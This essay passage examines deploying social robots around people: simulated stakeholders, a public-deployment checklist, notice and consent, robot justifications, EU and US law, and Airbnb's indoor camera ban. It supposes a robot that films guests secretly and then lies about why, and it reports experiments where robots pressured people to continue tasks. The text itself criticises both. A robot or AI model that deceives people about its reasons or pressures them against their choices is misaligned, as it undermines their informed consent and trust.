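Designers may want to simulate people instead of asking them. Han and colleagues based the labels in their benchmark on stakeholders' reactions, citing value sensitive design as one reason, but they used language models to write those reactions. The household scenes drew on details such as age, health and occupation from respondents to a survey covering 64 countries. This is a practical way to label nearly 60,000 robot actions for a test, but designers who have misunderstood what guests want can't find that out from a simulated guest.

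*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) offers more practical help, mainly for researchers who test robots in places such as stations and museums. Its 48 topics are arranged by subject (the robot, the people in the study or the public site) and by stage (before, during or after the deployment).

When a robot is used around people who didn't choose it, researchers should get approval from whoever runs the site, inform the public, keep emergency exits clear and stay in touch with people who work there, such as janitors and security guards. They should make sure data protection signs are visible and give passers-by a way to contact them, for instance to have their data removed. Afterwards, they should tell the public what they learned.

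The checklist grew out of the research team's experience and interviews with six other experts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet discussed it with an expert who could offer a global south perspective. They also didn't interview passers-by, so the checklist reflects what researchers have learned to worry about. A pedestrian or a janitor might have added something else, such as a limit on how often the robot may block a corridor.

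The experts also disagreed about where to start. One would visit the site first and let it influence the choice of robot, while another would choose the robot first. The order can affect how much say local people have. If the team has already bought a robot with a camera, staff may be able to change its route, but they'll find it harder to get one without a camera.

A researcher who follows the checklist can still mislead people. One expert, whose study used eye tracking, added a "cover story" to explain it to members of the public. A cover story can be a simple explanation, but in research it can also be a misleading one that keeps participants from guessing a study's purpose. The checklist's advice to inform the public is useful only if what the researchers say is true.

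### What consultation cannot settle

Somebody has to decide whom to invite to a consultation. A care home can talk to its current residents but not to those who will move in next year. The owner of a holiday house can ask former guests, but that leaves out people who refuse to stay in houses with cameras. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the people who supply the data represent the population whose preferences should count. The organiser of a consultation has to make sure they do, and can easily skew the group, for example by holding the meeting while half the residents are asleep.

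The number of people from each group matters too. If twenty guests and two owners vote on the cameras, the guests will probably win, but only because the organiser invited more of them. Giving both groups the same number of votes avoids this, but it decides in advance that owners as a group should count as much as guests. Neither arrangement is neutral, and the participants can't choose between them by voting unless they have already agreed on how to count those votes.

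People may also understand each other fully and still disagree. The owner and the guest may both accept that guests hate being filmed and that burglary is a real risk, but differ on which matters more. More interviews could show how many people hold each view, but not which view should prevail.

Somebody therefore needs the authority to decide, preferably somebody who gains little either way. A booking platform could set the same weight for every house it lists, but it earns money from both owners and guests and may fear losing one group more than the other. A care home could let a council of residents, relatives and staff set the weights and publish its reasons, so that people who disagree know what to challenge. The home would have to agree beforehand to accept decisions it dislikes. It would also need a rule for tied votes, because if the manager breaks ties, the home sets the weights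 whenever the council is evenly split.

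## Disclosure, consent and legal limits on the deployer

A council of residents, relatives and staff takes time to set up, and the owner of a holiday house is unlikely to convene one. A simpler proposal is to let a deployer put its own goals first as long as it announces them. The owner adds a line about filming to the listing, travellers who mind book somewhere else, and those who come have agreed to be filmed.

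The proposal lets each guest decide whether security matters more than privacy, so nobody has to decide that for everyone. People who don't care about cameras can still stay in the house, perhaps for less money. An honest notice would also end the deception, though not the filming. But the proposal works only if the notice contains what people need to know and they can act on it.

### Three things a notice can disclose

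A sign with the words "This robot records video" gives Alex enough information to close the bedroom door, but it doesn't disclose who will watch the video.

A notice can also disclose whom the robot works for, as in "The owner can watch the recordings, and the manufacturer keeps copies to train its software." Alex can then judge how much the filming matters. This information is useful even when a robot records nothing. If a robot recommends a nap at three, for example, the resident needs to know whether the time was chosen to suit the staff.

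Finally, a notice can tell people what the robot will do when their interests conflict. In the holiday house, it might read, "If you ask the robot to stop filming, it will continue unless the owner agrees." The senior centre's robot would give this kind of notice if it warned a resident that it would tell the nurse about anything dangerous. Deployers probably find this the hardest notice to write, because they first have to decide whose wishes the robot will follow.

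A deployer can truthfully announce that a robot is recording while leaving everything else vague. A notice such as "Cameras operate for safety and service quality" could cover catching burglars, counting guests and training software. If the announcement is meant to entitle the deployer to put their own goals first, the deployer should at least state those goals in it and tell guests what happens if they object.

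### Why a notice may not produce consent

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, James Berzuk and colleagues apply informed consent to social robots. Doctors and medical researchers must meet this standard, which requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and decide freely. For example, a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A notice that a robot "processes visual data to improve its service" could mislead guests in much the same way.

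A robot's appearance can also make the notice less effective, because it shows little of what the robot can do. Customers have a rough idea of what a human salesperson can notice about them, but a sales robot could analyse their facial movements with high-speed cameras and search their social media posts during the conversation. Berzuk and colleagues use "design congruence" for the match between a robot's appearance and its abilities, and "perceptual congruence" for the match between what people believe about the interaction and what is happening. They think every social robot has some mismatch, since even a smile suggests a friendliness that the robot doesn't have.

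Alex might therefore read on Monday that the housekeeping robot records video, then walk past it in a towel on Wednesday because it seems busy cleaning the floor.

Some experiments suggest that robots can influence people who know they are free to refuse. In one that Berzuk and colleagues describe, participants could stop a tedious task at any time, but a robot urged them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Nearly half kept going. Some said they obeyed because they believed robots couldn't respond to anything new. In another experiment, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background.

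The researchers acknowledge that such experiments often rely on staged situations that exaggerate the effect. The results show that a robot can pressure someone who is making a decision, but not how often an ordinary robot in a hallway does so. Still, a right to withdraw consent protects people less if they have to exercise it while a robot keeps asking them to continue.

Consent is also weak when people can't easily refuse. Lawyers call a take-it-or-leave-it agreement a contract of adhesion. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of parents who want a robot to help their autistic child. The parents may feel they need the robot, but they must accept the company's terms or go without it. Courts have struck down some such contracts, but they usually don't void one just because it is a bad deal.

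Whether a notice helps Alex depends partly on when it comes. A notice in the listing gives Alex a choice if other houses are available, but a card on the kitchen table comes too late for Alex to cancel. Even an early notice may not help a care home resident much, since few people can turn down a place in a home because of its robot.

Attachment can also make it hard to stop using a product. In 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika switched off its erotic conversations. According to Berzuk and colleagues, users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for users whose "relationship" with the chatbot had begun before the change. Those users had presumably chosen the product freely at the start, but a user who dreads losing a companion robot may accept almost any new terms its maker sends two years later.

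The law usually treats vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks, such as being a child. Berzuk and colleagues cite Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo's argument that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that designers can deliberately create it. A capable adult can therefore validly consent to a robot on the first day and be much less able to refuse it later.

Other people never get a chance to consent. Alex's friend hasn't seen the listing, and a parent who agrees to a therapy robot does so for a child who may not understand that it can pass on secrets. These people have to rely mainly on legal duties that don't depend on consent. Such duties can also protect people who did choose to take part. In Canada, for instance, a bar must take steps to keep its customers safe even though they chose to drink, because it profits from selling them something that weakens their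 judgement. Berzuk and colleagues argue that companies should likewise be responsible for the risks they create when they use a robot's social behaviour to make people less cautious.

They want designers to be as open as possible about the mismatch and, where they can, to limit it to things that hardly affect the decision to interact. They don't conclude that social robots and consent are incompatible. By this standard, the housekeeper could have a painted smile, but its design shouldn't suggest that it can't see. A recording light that the owner can't disable would let both Alex and the friend know whenever the camera is recording. They still wouldn't know who is watching, and Alex couldn't easily refuse to be recorded, having nowhere else to sleep.

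### Giving a reason afterwards

If a deployer hasn't disclosed what the robot does, the robot may have to account for it after somebody finds out. Rosero and colleagues distinguish an explanation from a justification, which appeals to a higher-priority norm. For example, a robot that recorded guests could explain the video by saying "The owner switched on recording," or try to justify it by saying "There have been robberies, and guests' safety comes first."

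Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips, who also worked on the holiday house experiment, compared the two kinds of answer in a 2023 paper whose title states the result, *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. The difference makes sense, because an explanation can confirm that the robot did something wrong on purpose, while a justification gives people a reason to judge it less harshly.

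Related experiments suggest that a good answer has a limited effect. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested a system that answers questions about a robot's choices, such as why the robot didn't leave a store while holding everything. People used five-point scales to rate either the system's answers or those of one of two comparison versions. The system's answers scored higher for ease of understanding than either alternative (p < .001 for both).

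They also rated their trust in the robot's "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The version they saw accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust, F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005, but the system's advantage over one of the alternatives was not statistically significant (p = .060). People's understanding of a robot's reasons can therefore improve much more than their trust in it.

The type of reason a robot gives for its behaviour may matter less than a deployer would hope. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to their own advantage, other people's advantage, or what was good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the type of reason made no significant difference to their judgements. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for behaviour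 related to liberty and oppression if it appealed to what was normal, but the type of reason didn't significantly affect how much they trusted it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Malle and Phillips. Several of the five reasons could serve as justifications, so the experiment partly compared one justification with another. The experiment gives a deployer little reason to expect that better wording will save a robot's reputation.

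The timing of disclosure also matters because lost trust can be hard to repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier attempts to repair trust with apologies, denials, promises and explanations. After several violations, none of these fully repaired people's trust in a robot's integrity. An apology can help if people blame an error on incompetence, but few guests would think a hidden camera was a mistake.

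In another experiment described there, people in a simulated emergency were less likely to follow a robot out of the building if it had tried to repair trust after a violation instead of during it. *When Robots Say No* therefore tests explanations that a robot gives while departing from an instruction. The owner of the holiday house can't use that timing, because a robot that justified its filming while it filmed would reveal the secret.

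An act isn't permissible just because its justification satisfies everyone. Malle and Phillips studied criticism and trust, and people can forgive something that was wrong. Suppose the owner had the robot film to count the people sleeping in the house, but the robot tells Alex it filmed because of the robberies. Alex may believe this and blame the robot less, but the filming is no better justified, and the robot has also lied.

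A maker therefore shouldn't let a robot choose whichever justification calms people best. The robot should give the reason its deployer actually had, and that reason must have been good enough before the filming started. Justifying the filming afterward also can't give Alex back the chance to object.

### Which laws bind which party

Some legal limits apply even if a deployer announces what it is doing. The main European Union and United States rules bind different parties:

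| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: harmful manipulation | Makers and deployers | They may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| EU AI Act: exploiting vulnerability | Makers and deployers | They may not exploit somebody's age, disability, or social or economic situation with the same kind of result |
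| EU AI Act: emotion recognition | Makers and deployers | They may not infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| EU AI Act: transparency | Makers, and deployers that use emotion recognition | Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Deployers must tell people when emotion recognition is in use |
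| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data | They need a legal basis and must tell people who is collecting their data and why |
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | They may not treat consumers unfairly or deceptively |

The AI Act's three bans have applied since February 2025, and these transparency duties since August 2026. An owner who rents out a house is probably acting professionally, so the Act's exception for personal use wouldn't apply.

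The ban on manipulation probably doesn't cover the filming in the holiday house. For it to apply, the deception must distort a decision in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Alex behaves differently because the camera is hidden, but significant harm would be hard to show if nobody published the video. The recording also may not involve AI. The ban is more likely to cover a companion robot that manipulates a lonely man into signing over his savings. The ban contains no general exception for manipulation that the deployer has announced.

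The ban on exploiting vulnerability could protect Maria from a robot that used her dementia to sell her things. It probably doesn't prohibit a comforting lie that does her no significant harm. It also doesn't mention attachment to a robot, a vulnerability that the robot's design can create. A healthy, prosperous adult attached to a companion robot would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

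The limit on emotion recognition would bar a care home from using its robot to read care assistants' faces to find out who was fed up. The ban exists partly because employers have more power than employees, which also makes employees' consent unreliable. Residents aren't at work, so the ban generally wouldn't stop the robot from reading their faces, although the home would have to tell them.

The AI Act's general duty to tell people they are dealing with AI adds little for a physical robot, because people can usually see that it is a machine. A maker could comply without disclosing that the robot records, whom it works for or what it does in a conflict. The duty also covers only dealings with AI, so the maker doesn't have to reveal that a person is steering the robot remotely.

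Data protection law is more useful to people on camera. Under the GDPR, somebody who films an identifiable person normally has to tell them at the time who is responsible for the data, what it is for, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. An owner in the EU who secretly filmed Alex would almost certainly violate these duties. The duties also cover Alex's friend, because they don't depend on a contract.

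However, the GDPR requires the owner to have a legal basis for the filming as well as to give notice. Consent counts only if people give it freely and can withdraw it, which would be hard to show for a guest who can't cancel or a friend whom nobody asked. The owner would more likely claim a "legitimate interest" in protecting the property, but that claim fails if the interests or rights of the people on camera outweigh it. The owner makes this judgement first, and a regulator or court can overrule it. In this respect, the GDPR conflicts with the proposal that deployers may do whatever they announce.

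The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, which leaves visitors to a private home with less protection. But in 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that this exception didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It presumably wouldn't cover an owner who films paying guests either. A robot maker that keeps images for its own purposes has duties under the GDPR even if the robot belongs to a private household.

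The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule against unfair and deceptive practices. It considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

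The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that the FTC is the best agency to protect people who buy and interact with consumer robots, because it has experience with companies' communications, procedures and product design. Design is especially important with robots because their appearance can mislead people even when nobody says anything false. Berzuk and colleagues cite the article for the example of Boxie, an MIT robot that got people to reveal a great deal about themselves because it was cute and unthreatening.

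In 2012, the FTC dealt with a case that resembles the holiday house. It acted against seven companies that rented out computers and against DesignerWare, which made the tracking software on them. The software could secretly take pictures through the webcams in people's homes. The companies could say they needed to find missing computers, much as the owner of the house might cite burglary. The FTC held both DesignerWare and the rental companies responsible, and all of them settled.

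Filming is harder to call deceptive if the owner announces it, but it might still be unfair. Alex could reasonably avoid the filming if the listing disclosed it before the booking, but not if the notice appeared after the last date for cancelling. A care home resident might never be able to avoid being filmed. To prove unfairness, the FTC would also have to show substantial injury. Alex can't sue under Section 5 because only the FTC can enforce it, and the FTC can't pursue every owner. State laws on consumer protection and secret recording may give guests other remedies.

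None of the rules in the table generally requires a deployer to announce whose instructions the robot will follow when people disagree.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, could fill part of this gap. It sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems and treats users, the public and accident investigators as separate groups, so a maker can't meet the standard for every group with a manual that only the buyer sees. Rosero and colleagues suggest that robots could support this kind of transparency by naming the norms behind their behaviour.

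IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. A care home could require a certain level of transparency towards visitors in its contract to buy a robot. Otherwise, a maker faces no penalty for ignoring the standard, although a company that falsely claimed to follow it might be deceiving its customers.

### Removing the option instead of announcing it

Airbnb used to allow indoor cameras in common areas if they were visible and the host disclosed them in the listing. In March 2024, the company announced a ban on all indoor security cameras, regardless of their purpose, location or disclosure. The ban followed many reports of hidden cameras over the years, according to *Airbnb bans all indoor security cameras* (Mohtasham, 2024). Most of the more than seven million listings hadn't reported an indoor camera, so the ban probably didn't affect most hosts.

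Airbnb's *Restrictions on security cameras and other devices in homes*, in force since April 30, 2024, prohibits indoor cameras even if they are switched off. This is sensible, because a guest usually can't tell whether a camera is off. The ban also covers shared spaces when a guest rents only a private room, so hosts can't have cameras even in living rooms they use themselves. Airbnb exempts certain listings where the law requires a camera and the company approves it. Fox Business' *Airbnb bans use of all indoor security cameras* reports that Airbnb investigates violations and may remove the listing or the host's account.

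Hidden cameras were already against the rules. The change makes violations easier to recognise, because a guest who finds a camera in the living room no longer has to check whether the listing mentioned it, and a host can't answer a complaint by pointing to the description.

Disclosure protects guests who read the listing, understand it and have somewhere else to go. It also allows a camera for guests who want one, such as those who would like someone to watch the house while they are at the beach. A ban removes that choice and deprives some hosts of a useful way to protect their property. But it protects Alex when every other house is full, and it protects the friend and any children, who would not have read the listing. They don't have to show that their privacy matters more than the owner's security, because Airbnb has already decided that it does inside the house.

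Airbnb still lets hosts film the front door if the listing mentions it, which is close to the compromise of an openly announced entrance camera. As of May 2024, its policy also prohibited cameras over more private outdoor areas, such as an enclosed shower or sauna. The company therefore treats disclosure as enough where people expect less privacy.

A housekeeping robot that records video indoors breaks Airbnb's ban on indoor cameras. If its camera only helps it avoid chair legs and stores nothing, it's less clear whether the ban applies. A strict reading would exclude the robot, because the ban covers even cameras that are switched off. But a host might call it a smart home device, and Airbnb encouraged hosts to disclose those without requiring it. The same copy of the policy allowed voice assistants, so a robot that listens to guests might be acceptable even though one that films them isn't.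 Guests may most need notice of the devices the ban doesn't cover.

Removing the camera also doesn't change whose instructions the robot follows. A housekeeping robot without a camera could still press guests to pay for a late checkout, or mop at six because the owner prefers it.

The ban on indoor cameras suits holiday houses because few guests need one and most stay only briefly. A care home that copied it would take a safeguard away from a resident who often falls and wants staff to see when it happens. The home could instead keep cameras out of bedrooms unless the resident asks for one and anyone who shares the room agrees, so that nobody has to refuse a camera the home has already installed. If a resident can no longer decide, a relative or another representative who doesn't work for the home could decide for her.
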